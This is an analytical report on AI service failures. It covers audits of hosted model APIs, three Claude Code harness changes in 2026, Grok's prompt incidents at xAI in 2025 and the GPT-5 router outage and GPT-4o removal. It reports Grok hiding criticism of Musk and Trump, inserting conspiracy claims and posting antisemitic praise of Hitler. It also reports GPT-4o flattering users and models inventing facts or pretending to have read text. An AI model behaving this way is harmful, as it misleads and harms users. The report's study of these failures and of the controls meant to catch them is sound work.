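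An exact match with a reference doesn't prove that the output is right. If a template leaves out a marker, a reference made with the same template will contain the same mistake. The reference has to come from separate software, which introduces harmless differences. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) traced one deviation at the hosting company Hugging Face to a missing space at the start of its answers. Moving a Llama model from one type of Nvidia chip to another set off the paper's main test 9% of the time, while the copies at Nebius and Novita set it off at least 96% of the time.

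Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a broader set of six tests, including long math problems that can expose memory faults and quantization damage missed by short tests. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also found that wrong sampling settings had caused many of the poor scores people reported for Kimi K2 Thinking, so its service now enforces the temperature and top-p values in thinking mode.

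Simple checks take much less money or time. Parikh's whole audit cost $7.20, and Patodiya's screening test of 15 programming tasks typically takes 30 seconds per file. Patodiya sampled 66 of the files that passed, and none was completely broken. But one 2-bit file that passed solved only 10 of 49 further tasks, while a 4-bit version of the same model solved 28.

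## How did three product changes make Claude Code worse in spring 2026?

In March and April 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic traced the problems to the harness (the software around the models), not to the models' weights or the servers that ran them.

Claude Code works in a loop. A programmer describes a task, and the harness sends a request to Anthropic's API. The model answers with a tool call, such as a command to open a file. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This often repeats dozens of times for one task. Each request contains a system prompt, the conversation so far and settings such as the effort level. Anthropic changed all three parts within six weeks.

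| Change | Part of the request | Active in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Settings | March 4 to April 7 (34 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated clearing of reasoning | Conversation history | March 26 to April 10 (15 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit | System prompt | April 16 to April 20 (4 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic said its API was unaffected. Companies that called the API from their own programs wrote their own system prompts, chose their own effort levels and managed their own history, so none of the changes reached them. The changes did also affect Cowork and the Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents.

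### The effort setting

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set Claude Code's default effort to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and the extra thinking also counted against their usage limits. In response, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, judging that shorter waits were worth slightly worse answers.

A small average drop in performance can mean a large drop for some users. In a hypothetical example, medium effort works as well as high effort on the easiest 90% of tasks but lowers the success rate on the hardest 10% from 60% to 40%. The average success rate falls by two percentage points, but someone who works only on the hardest tasks sees a drop of 20 points.

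Small tests can miss such a difference. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran a mid-tier model 18 times at low, medium and high effort, on a piece of code with eight planted faults and on ten math and counting problems. Every run got full marks, and the only visible effect of high effort was that runs took longer, by about half on the code. Saxton notes that the results aren't evidence about long, hard work. He also quotes a September 2026 post in which Anthropic warned that too much effort "can degrade answer quality".

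In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended the medium default on Hacker News, posting as bcherny. He called it a "sweet spot" between intelligence, speed and cost for most users. He wrote that the team prefers not to change settings on users' behalf, so it had announced this change in a dialog box that let people opt out. One programmer replied that he had learned of the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and that fixing the results had taken him perhaps a day.

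Most users kept the medium default despite Anthropic's notices, but that doesn't show they preferred it, since they may not have known what they were missing. On April 7, Anthropic responded to complaints by restoring high effort as the default. Opus 4.7, released later that month, defaulted to an even higher level called xhigh.

### The reasoning that kept disappearing

The March 26 change was meant to save users money and time. Claude Code relies on prompt caching, in which the API stores the processed form of a recent request and reuses it for the next one. After a period of inactivity, the API discards the stored copy to make room for others, so the next message is a cache miss and the API has to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* repeats an extreme example from Cherny, in which a user returns to a 900,000-token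 conversation after an hour and the first new message uses up a significant part of their limit, especially on the cheaper Pro plan.

Anthropic's engineers decided to shorten such conversations by removing old reasoning when a user came back after more than an hour. The cache was empty by then, so removing text cost nothing extra. Claude Code was supposed to do this for one request, then go back to keeping all new reasoning. Because of the bug, it instead sent an instruction to keep only the most recent block of reasoning with every later request until the user closed the program.

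To illustrate the difference, suppose a programmer asks Claude Code why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. In the first turn, Claude reasons in two blocks. In block A, it rules out a fault at the payment company. In block B, it works out that the shop resends payments when the network is slow, and that it must keep doing so because some payments would otherwise never arrive. The programmer then goes to lunch for 90 minutes.

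In the second turn, Claude fixes the problem by giving each payment an ID and refusing to charge the same ID twice. In its reasoning, block C, it decides to store the IDs in the database because a restart would erase them from memory. In the third turn, it writes a test, and its reasoning is in block D. In the fourth turn, the programmer wants the checkout to run faster.

| Turn | Task | Earlier reasoning available, intended code | Earlier reasoning available, faulty code |
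|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the cause | None | None |
| 2, after the break | Fix it | B | B |
| 3 | Write a test | B, C | C |
| 4 | Speed up the checkout | B, C, D | D |

Both versions drop block A after the break, and the example assumes it stays dropped. The two versions behave identically in turn 2, so a tester who sent only one message after the break would have found nothing wrong. By turn 4, the faulty version has lost the reasons for both earlier decisions. The context still contains Claude's edits, its messages and the files it opened. These show that the database lookup slows down the checkout but not why the lookup is there, so Claude might move the IDs into memory, where the next restart would erase them. Or it might reopen the same files to repeat reasoning it had already done in turn 1. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, as one would expect from a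 model that had lost its earlier reasoning.

The problem was worse for people who sent a follow-up while Claude was using a tool. The harness treated the message as a new turn, so Claude could lose even the reasoning behind the step it was carrying out.

Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. A cache can reuse stored text only up to the first point where a new request differs from the previous one. The faulty code removed another block of reasoning from the middle of each request, so the API had to process everything after that point again.

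Suppose a conversation has 100,000 tokens, a cached token counts a tenth as much as a new one, and the user sends ten short messages after a break. If only the first message misses the cache, the ten messages use the equivalent of about 190,000 new tokens (100,000 + 9 × 10,000). If all ten miss it completely, they use about 1,000,000, more than five times as much. The actual increase was probably smaller, because the text before the first deletion could still come from the cache. Anthropic has not published a figure for the increase.

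Anthropic called stale sessions a "corner case", but they were normal for some users. When Willison read the company's account, he had 11 sessions that he had left for an hour or more, and he had closed dozens of others that week. He estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Afterward it gave the same code to its AI review tool. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, but it is only one bug, which the engineers already knew was there. Opus 4.7 was also not released until three weeks after the bug was.

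### The 25-word limit

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, which Anthropic says helps it with hard problems but also produces more tokens. While adapting Claude Code to the model in the weeks before its release, engineers added two limits to the system prompt: at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 words in a final response unless the task needed more detail.

These limits applied to the text that users see, not to the model's separate reasoning, and Anthropic has not explained why they made the model's code worse. One plausible reason is that the model reads its own notes as it works, and twenty-five words may be too few to record which of three test failures matters and why.

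Anthropic's internal testing had missed the problem. After users complained, engineers tested the effect of removing individual lines of the prompt, using a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the length limits had lowered the score by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

A difference of 3% is hard to measure. If a model that solves 80% of tasks took a 500-task test twice with the same prompt, its two scores would typically differ by about 2.5 percentage points by chance. Each version would need about 1,400 tasks for a three-point drop to be twice the typical chance difference. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) also reports that the configuration of the computers running a test can alone change scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models on a leaderboard.

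*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at Shandong University ran five models in three harnesses, one of them Claude Code, on nearly 500 programming tasks. The most elaborate and the simplest harnesses had equivalent success rates within a margin of five percentage points, while the third harness did worse. Changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same setup. A study with a five-point margin could easily have missed the effect of Anthropic's length limit.

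Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or say how many evaluations it had run. If it ran 20, one might well have shown a drop by chance. Chance is less likely because two models showed the same drop, though they share much of their design and were given the same test. Even on this evidence, removing the line was sensible, since the only downside was some longer replies.

Deleting one line at a time can also hide a line's effect. If two lines both call for short answers, deleting either one may change little because the other still applies. This may have happened in Claude Code. InfoQ reports that after Anthropic had removed the limit, a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in the system prompt, including the words "short and concise". The user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits, which the user blamed on the prompt and on training, and said the output improved.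 InfoQ takes this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script changed several things at once, and "short and concise" is not the wording of the limit that Anthropic had promised to remove.

### How users and Anthropic responded

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's early replies than about the faults. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Its executives then attributed the trouble to changes made to improve speed and respond to feedback about token use, and pointed out that the public changelog had listed them. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and several canceled their subscriptions.

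One commenter quoted by InfoQ doubted Anthropic's reasons, suspecting that the company had wanted to make idle sessions cheaper for itself and that "latency" was "a convenient excuse". The two motives are hard to separate, because processing fewer tokens and lowering effort both save the user's allowance as well as Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic was short of capacity that spring. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* puts the recent availability of its API at 98.95%, against a usual 99.99% for cloud services. But the caching bug made the API process more text, so at least that part of the decline can't have been a way to save money.

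The outside measurements Nolan cites are weak evidence of how much worse Claude Code became. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. His figure is based on defects, security problems and completion rates, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which also concerns only one of the three changes. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1, a model from the previous year, so the test shows a lasting weakness rather than a sudden decline.

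Anthropic published its explanation on April 23. It thanked users for their reports and wrote, "This isn't the experience users should expect from Claude Code", but did not explicitly apologize. It promised stricter testing of prompt changes and reset all subscribers' usage limits that day. The reset most helped people who had nearly used up their allowance. It didn't help those who had already canceled, or make up for the days some users had spent repairing bad code.

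### Complaints that the three changes don't explain

None of the three changes was active before March 4 or between April 10 and April 16. But VentureBeat reported that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at AMD, had analyzed 6,852 of her session files and dated the start of the decline to February.

Cherny described a possible fourth cause. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think at each turn. After reading five transcripts from a dissatisfied user, Cherny wrote that every request had used high effort, so the medium default was not the cause. In the turns where Claude had invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, it had not reasoned at all, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking sometimes allowed too little reasoning, and he gave the user a setting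 to turn it off. Five transcripts can't show how common this was, and Anthropic's later account doesn't mention it.

Reddit users also complained that Claude Code handed subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in a detailed log. Anthropic didn't address that complaint in its account either. One user quoted by Nolan said Claude Code had been "barely usable" in the couple of days before Anthropic published the account, when all three repairs were supposedly in place.

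As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published a similar account of any later decline in Claude Code's quality. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports a fault affecting Claude Code on November 27, but it describes an increase in failed requests rather than worse answers. Anthropic released a fix six minutes after first posting the notice.

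## Who changed Grok's instructions in 2025, and did xAI's controls work?

Instructions that xAI says it never meant to use reached Grok's users three times in 2025. By the company's account, an employee added one without permission in February, somebody got around the review process in May, and a software update brought back retired instructions in July.

Grok answers questions on its own website and on X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns. On X, a user tags @grok in a post and the bot replies publicly in the thread. The bot on X has its own system prompt.

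### February: the ignored sources

Within days of Grok 3's release in February 2025, users got it to say that Donald Trump and Elon Musk deserved the death penalty. xAI quickly added a line to the prompt to stop Grok from commenting on such cases. That weekend, people asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and saw in its displayed reasoning an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reports one successful attempt to reproduce the behavior. By Sunday morning, February 23, Grok was mentioning Trump again.

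Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", according to Babuschkin. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out. He thought the episode showed the system working as it should, because xAI kept its prompts open.

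Openness helped users find the instruction, but nothing stopped it from going live. It is unclear which control failed. If the employee asked nobody, then nobody reviewed the change, but The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the review process missed the change before a larger update. xAI did not name the employee or say how many answers the instruction affected.

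The incident happened in February 2025, but some later accounts date it to February 2024, including the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of an index that compares AI companies, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Nolan's article, published on February 24, 2025, describes Grok 3 as a week old, and Babuschkin's posts are dated February 23, 2025.

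In April, after the instruction was removed, The Decoder again asked Grok about the largest source of misinformation. Both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now answered that it was difficult to identify. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected retraining or some adjustment of the model's output. A change to something the two models shared, such as the search tool, seems at least as likely, because they were trained separately but their answers changed in the same way. When someone asked xAI to be more open about its other ways of steering Grok, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

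### May 14: "white genocide" in answers about baseball

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone edited the prompt for the Grok bot on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's pay, HBO's name changes, a wrestling match and a picture of a dog. The phrase comes from a far-right conspiracy theory. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organized killings of white farmers.

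When users complained that an answer was off topic, Grok apologized and then brought up South Africa again because the edited prompt was still in place.

The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits New York Times reporter Aric Toler with documenting the pattern first. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then announced that an "unauthorized modification" had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in violation of its policies and values.

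The known wording of the edit is unofficial. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* gives a version that applied "even if the query is unrelated", which would explain the baseball answers. The Decoder shows a text from Grok itself that instructed the bot to be skeptical of mainstream narratives. Chatbots can garble or invent their instructions when users ask for them, so neither text is certain to be accurate.

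On May 15, Grok also wrote that it was skeptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Accounts differ on whether xAI blamed the same edit. The Decoder wrote that the company had not clarified the connection, while *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee* reports that it did attribute the remark to the edit. Grok had stopped talking about South Africa on May 14, and xAI did not publish when it restored the old prompt. If xAI restored it before Grok made the Holocaust remark, the edit could not have caused the remark.

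xAI has not publicly identified the person who made the edit. It did not explain how that person could get so far into the system unnoticed, as heise online pointed out, or what happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI's promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review suggests an insider. Musk had been promoting claims about white genocide himself, which made many observers suspicious. But an employee who shared Musk's views, or hoped to please him, could have had the same motive, and no public evidence shows who it was.

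### July 7–8: the return of old instructions

On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the holiday weekend, the company added an instruction to its published prompt that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", Czopek reports.

The worst posts came on Tuesday, July 8. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok answered with an antisemitic remark about the surname. When a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

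xAI apologized on the night of July 11. It traced the posts to an update that had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, in code "upstream" of the bot, which presumably means code that prepares the model's input. The update unexpectedly included deprecated instructions, meaning instructions that the company had retired. It ran for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on July 8, when xAI disabled the bot. xAI did not describe this update as unauthorized. It blamed an "unintended action", as quoted in TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

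At about the time the 16 hours ended, Grok called the posts an error "from an earlier model iteration". xAI later wrote that the model was not at fault. A chatbot has no special knowledge of a bug in the software around it, so Grok's explanation is weak evidence of the cause.

xAI's engineers used ablations to find which lines of the prompt mattered. They blamed the line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and two others. One told Grok to understand the tone and context of a post and "Reflect that in your response". The other told it to reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said. xAI published neither the results of these tests nor the number of offensive posts. It is also unknown when the company had last used the lines on purpose and why they were still in its code.

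### How matching a tone amplifies it

An instruction to match someone's tone is harmless in most threads, where it makes a bot cheerful with cheerful people and brief with brief ones. But it also makes the bot's politeness depend on whoever tags it.

An invented scale shows the effect. Suppose hostility runs from 0 to 10, and the bot left to itself would write at 1. If m is the weight that the prompt puts on the tone of the thread, t, the reply comes out at

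reply = (1 − m) × 1 + m × t

In a thread at 8, a bot with a weight of 0.2 replies at 2.4, which might read as a slightly sharp correction. With a weight of 0.9, it replies at 7.3 and sounds like another participant.

Copying alone never makes the reply more hostile than the thread. The third line could, because a bot that must be engaging without repeating the post has to add something new. If that adds one point of hostility, the reply rises to 8.3. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, so the bot reads its own words the next time someone tags it. xAI described a similar effect in the statement that Engadget reproduces, writing that the old lines made Grok build on whatever leanings users had already brought out in a thread, even hateful ones.

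The line about offending people removes a restraint that might have kept m low. Under ordinary instructions, a model's training to refuse hateful requests works against its tendency to fit in. xAI wrote that the old lines made Grok ignore its core values in some circumstances to give an engaging answer.

A reply bot also has a larger audience than a private chatbot. Someone who provokes a private chatbot into a hateful answer has to take a screenshot to spread it, but @grok posts its answers publicly under a well-known name. This attracts people who want to provoke it, and they can copy what worked for others.

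### What xAI's explanation leaves out

Musk's shorter explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. That fits the question about the historical figure, which invited the answer Grok gave, but it doesn't fit every post. The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified". He said Grok itself started one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges, in a thread with no earlier bigotry, and kept going while several users objected.

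If Johnston's description is right, matching the thread's tone can't be the whole cause, because on the invented scale a thread at 1 produces a reply at 1 whatever the weight. The Steinberg reply raises a similar problem. The troll's post, as Czopek describes it, was cruel but did not mention Jews, so Grok supplied the antisemitism. The line about not being afraid to offend could have contributed whatever users wrote, and xAI listed it as a cause. But all the effects xAI listed depended on what users had written.

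The dates are a second problem for xAI, because Grok was making such remarks before the faulty update of July 7. *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025) reported them on July 6. The user in the Hollywood exchange had asked a leading question, whether "a particular group" ran the industry, according to *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* (The Algemeiner). But *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* (Belanger, 2025) reports that Grok had earlier answered such claims by linking them to antisemitic myths, so something had changed before July 7. It could have been the "politically incorrect" line or some other part of the July 4 improvement, which Musk never described in detail.

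xAI switched off the bot, removed the "politically incorrect" line from its public prompt that night, and introduced a new model, Grok 4, the next day. Any of these steps could have reduced the antisemitic posts, so the way the incident ended doesn't show which change had caused them either.

Tests by The New York Times provide separate evidence that xAI's deliberate edits affected Grok's politics. The newspaper compared Grok's answers under different versions of the prompt, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially on government and the economy, although Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The tests show that a few words in the prompt, including words xAI chose on purpose, could noticeably change Grok's answers, but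 they don't show that the published line made Grok praise Hitler.

Most plausibly, the old instructions made a bad situation much worse. The posts praising Hitler fell within the 16 hours that xAI identified, and the tone-matching line explains why hostile threads went so badly. The earlier remarks and the unprompted ones must have had another cause. xAI could have tested this by running the same threads with only the old lines, only the "politically incorrect" line, both, and neither. If it did, it has not released the results.

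### The May promises, tested in July

After the May incident, xAI had made three promises. July tested all of them within eight weeks.

| Promise in May | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public can comment on every change | The old instructions ran for 16 hours without appearing there |
| Add checks so that employees can't change the prompt without review | A code update changed the prompt, and xAI did not say who had reviewed it |
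| Set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock | Staff noticed the posts on the morning of July 8, but the bot ran until about 3 p.m. |

xAI's most specific promise was to publish its prompts, so that the public could "give feedback to every prompt change that we make to Grok", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. But in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the line about offending people was missing from the entire history of the published prompts. xAI may have removed the line before it began publishing in May, which would be an innocent explanation for its absence from the older history. That would not explain why the public prompt differed from the running prompt on July 7 and 8.

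Willison blamed xAI's practice of updating the repository by hand and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically. Automatic publishing would have helped only if it had captured the final text that the model received. The July fault was in the code that supplied the instructions, so a tool that copied xAI's official prompt file might have published a version without the old lines while the model was receiving them.

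Publishing the prompts had some value, because it let journalists spot the "politically incorrect" line in the repository by July 7, before the worst posts appeared. But xAI had no obligation to respond to what outsiders noticed, and it kept the line until the bot's posts had become a serious problem.

xAI may have kept its promise about review in the narrow sense. It had promised to control employees' edits to the prompt, and in July the prompt changed as a side effect of editing something else. A reviewer reading the new code might have seen nothing offensive in it if the old instructions were stored in another file. In the copy of the July statement at *Groks instructies*, xAI maintains that it follows standard steps before it releases changes to the bot. Whatever these were, they did not catch the fault. A test that sent the updated bot a few hostile threads and read the replies might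 have.

The monitoring team was supposed to help xAI respond faster. Even if the staff noticed the posts just before noon in California, the bot kept running for about three more hours. In May, before the team existed, the bad replies had stopped within a few hours. The comparison is rough because nobody has published exact end times for May, but it gives no sign that xAI responded faster with the team in place. A short investigation might have been reasonable after a strange answer or two, but once the bot was repeatedly praising Hitler, xAI could have switched it off first and looked for the cause afterward.

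### The questions from Congress

On July 21, 2025, a bipartisan group of 14 senators and two House members sent Musk a letter saying that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (U.S. Senate, 2025). They asked for written answers by August 11.

The lawmakers asked which tests xAI runs before an update, whether any of them test for antisemitism, and whether there had been warning signs before the May and July releases. They also asked which checks xAI had introduced after promising them in May. This was the most useful question because xAI had announced the measures without describing them.

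The lawmakers also asked whether xAI had followed a different process for its July 4 update, but xAI blamed its July 7 update. The company could therefore have answered truthfully without mentioning the update it blamed. However, the question did cover the improvement that Musk had advertised, which xAI's own account left out.

xAI does not appear to have published a reply. It may have answered privately, but the public still doesn't know what the new checks were or whether the July update went through them.

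### The repository and later failures

At first xAI used the repository as it had promised. In mid-July 2025, it reported two problems with Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, and when they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the published prompt had not told the model to look up Musk's views. Reading the prompt would therefore not have revealed this behavior. xAI corrected both problems with new instructions and posted them on GitHub, where Willison (2025) could follow the edits line by line.

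In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute still described xAI's publication of its prompts as regular, but the updates then stopped. In September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, the company's name since August 2026, showed that the prompts had last changed on November 18, 2025. The company was still using GitHub and had updated three of its other repositories that month. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that the company released Grok 4.6 on August 12. That was almost nine months after the last published prompt change. The prompt may have stayed the same all that time, but xAI had edited it several times in July 2025 alone. In April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products.

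Lawyers have since used Grok's published prompts as evidence against xAI. In January 2026, X users got Grok to make sexualized images of real women and of children. The British politician Jess Asato, one of the targets, sued xAI. Her lawyers quote instructions that gave Grok "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and told it to "assume good intent", according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). AInauten's *Labour MP suing Elon Musk's xAI* reports that the lawyers took these quotes from publicly posted instructions.

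Asato's lawyers attribute Grok's behavior to its designers' choices rather than to a bug or a rogue edit, and they accuse xAI of weakening earlier safety filters. GDN Online points out that the prompt did contain a line against helping users who were clearly trying to commit crimes. xAI had not filed a defense when JURIST reported on the case in July. In November 2026, two US attorneys general sued Musk's companies on similar grounds, blaming the choices that went into building Grok (AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026)). If the courts accept these allegations, the cause will have been intended instructions that any reviewer at xAI could have read.

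In another failure, in August 2026, some Grok Lite users got strings of unrelated words, including several paragraphs of them in reply to a request for a PDF. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) quotes the company calling this a "rare temporary generation glitch". The company gave no specific cause and advised people to start a new chat. Some users still got gibberish after refreshing the page, and the official status page listed no incidents.

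## What failed at the GPT-5 launch, and why did users want GPT-4o back?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT on Thursday, August 7, 2025, the router that chose between GPT-5's models broke down for part of the day. OpenAI had also deliberately removed GPT-4o and other older models. The company said it had dealt with the breakdown by Friday, but the removal set off a protest that was still going when OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

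### The broken router

Paying users had previously picked a model from a menu. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) said they no longer needed to, because the router would choose between the fast model and the reasoning model for each task. People on paid plans could still select the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, by hand, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, while everyone else depended on the router.

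An invented example shows how much the router matters. Suppose the fast model solves 50% of hard tasks and the reasoning model solves 90%. If s is the share of hard tasks that the router sends to the reasoning model, the success rate is

success = s × 90% + (1 − s) × 50%

A router that sends all the hard tasks to the reasoning model gives a success rate of 90%. The rate falls to 60% if the router sends only a quarter of them, and to 50% if it stops working and everything goes to the fast model, even though neither model has changed. A benchmark run directly on the reasoning model would still show 90%, so the developer's test scores could look excellent while users got poor answers.

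OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Friday, August 8, that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" on Thursday because the "autoswitcher" was "out of commission for a chunk of the day" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the model would seem smarter from Friday on. He did not say exactly how long the outage lasted, what caused it or how many people it affected.

Altman also announced changes to the router's decision boundary, the difficulty above which a question goes to the reasoning model. Suppose the router rates each question's difficulty from 0 to 1 and uses the reasoning model above 0.8. A question rated 0.7 gets a fast answer even when all the software is working. Lowering the boundary to 0.6 would send that question to the reasoning model, which takes longer and uses more computing power. Altman said people should get the right model more often, but he did not say which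 way OpenAI moved the boundary.

*The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess* reports that the router kept choosing weaker models unless people added words like "think harder". The outage, a badly placed boundary between models, or both could have caused this. The launch therefore seems to have combined a breakdown with a design choice that OpenAI revised within a day.

The router caused only part of the disappointment. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto, fast, and thinking modes* reports that paying customers initially had far fewer reasoning requests than before, though OpenAI later reversed the cut by allowing up to 3,000 a week. Some people had also expected more from the model. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-5 scored 65.7% with high reasoning, slightly below the 66.7% of xAI's Grok 4 Thinking, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. A router fault can't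 explain that result because the testers chose the reasoning level themselves.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Fixing the router did not bring back GPT-4o, because the router chose only among GPT-5 models. OpenAI regarded GPT-5's fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and its reasoning model as the successor to o3. But users who had spent months learning how GPT-4o responded did not necessarily see the fast model as a replacement.

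Altman promised in his Friday post that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would watch how many did so before deciding how long to offer it. The model came back that weekend, at first behind a setting called "show legacy models". A few days later, OpenAI put it in the main menu for all paying users, next to new Auto, Fast and Thinking options for GPT-5. Free users did not get it back. Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* quotes Altman's promise that if OpenAI retired the model, "we will give plenty of notice".

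Even users who chose GPT-4o sometimes got answers from another model. On September 2, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Many users learned of this only later that month, and on September 27 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might "switch mid-chat" when a conversation became emotional. From October 3, OpenAI sent such conversations to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, which it had retrained to respond better to people in distress.

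OpenAI intended this behavior and had a safety reason for it. An April update had made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage some of their worst ideas. But people who valued GPT-4o for emotional support could now lose it in the conversations they had chosen it for. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

### Disrupted work and emotional attachment

Two studies have examined posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, which became the protest's name. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read them all and marked whether each expressed dependence on GPT-4o for practical work, emotional attachment to it, or both. The following breakdown is derived from Lai's totals.

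| What the post expressed | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence for work only | 99 | 6.7% |
| Attachment only | 309 | 20.9% |
| Both | 93 | 6.3% |
| Neither | 981 | 66.2% |

In the first group of complaints, one person who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow". As an example of attachment, Lai quotes a user who had named the chatbot and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

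Although about half the posts that mentioned work also expressed attachment, the two motives call for different remedies. A few months' notice would let a business test its prompts on another model, but it would only postpone the loss for the person who missed Rui.

Some users objected to the quality of GPT-5's answers, which other people could in principle check. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, paraphrases a user who relied on GPT-4o for critiques of fiction because it noticed symbolism and irony. The user complained that GPT-5 invented things twice in one session and pretended to have read the story. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the protest as grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss", but that interpretation is too broad to fit complaints like this one.

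Such complaints don't show that GPT-5 was worse in general, and some early ones may have been about the router. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions to the switch, quotes an English comment that the new version "struggles with reasoning and sometimes contradicts itself". A user could have written this after the router wrongly sent a hard question to the fast model. But fixing the router would not have helped a Japanese user, also quoted in the study, who had "cried all morning" over losing a model that felt like a friend.

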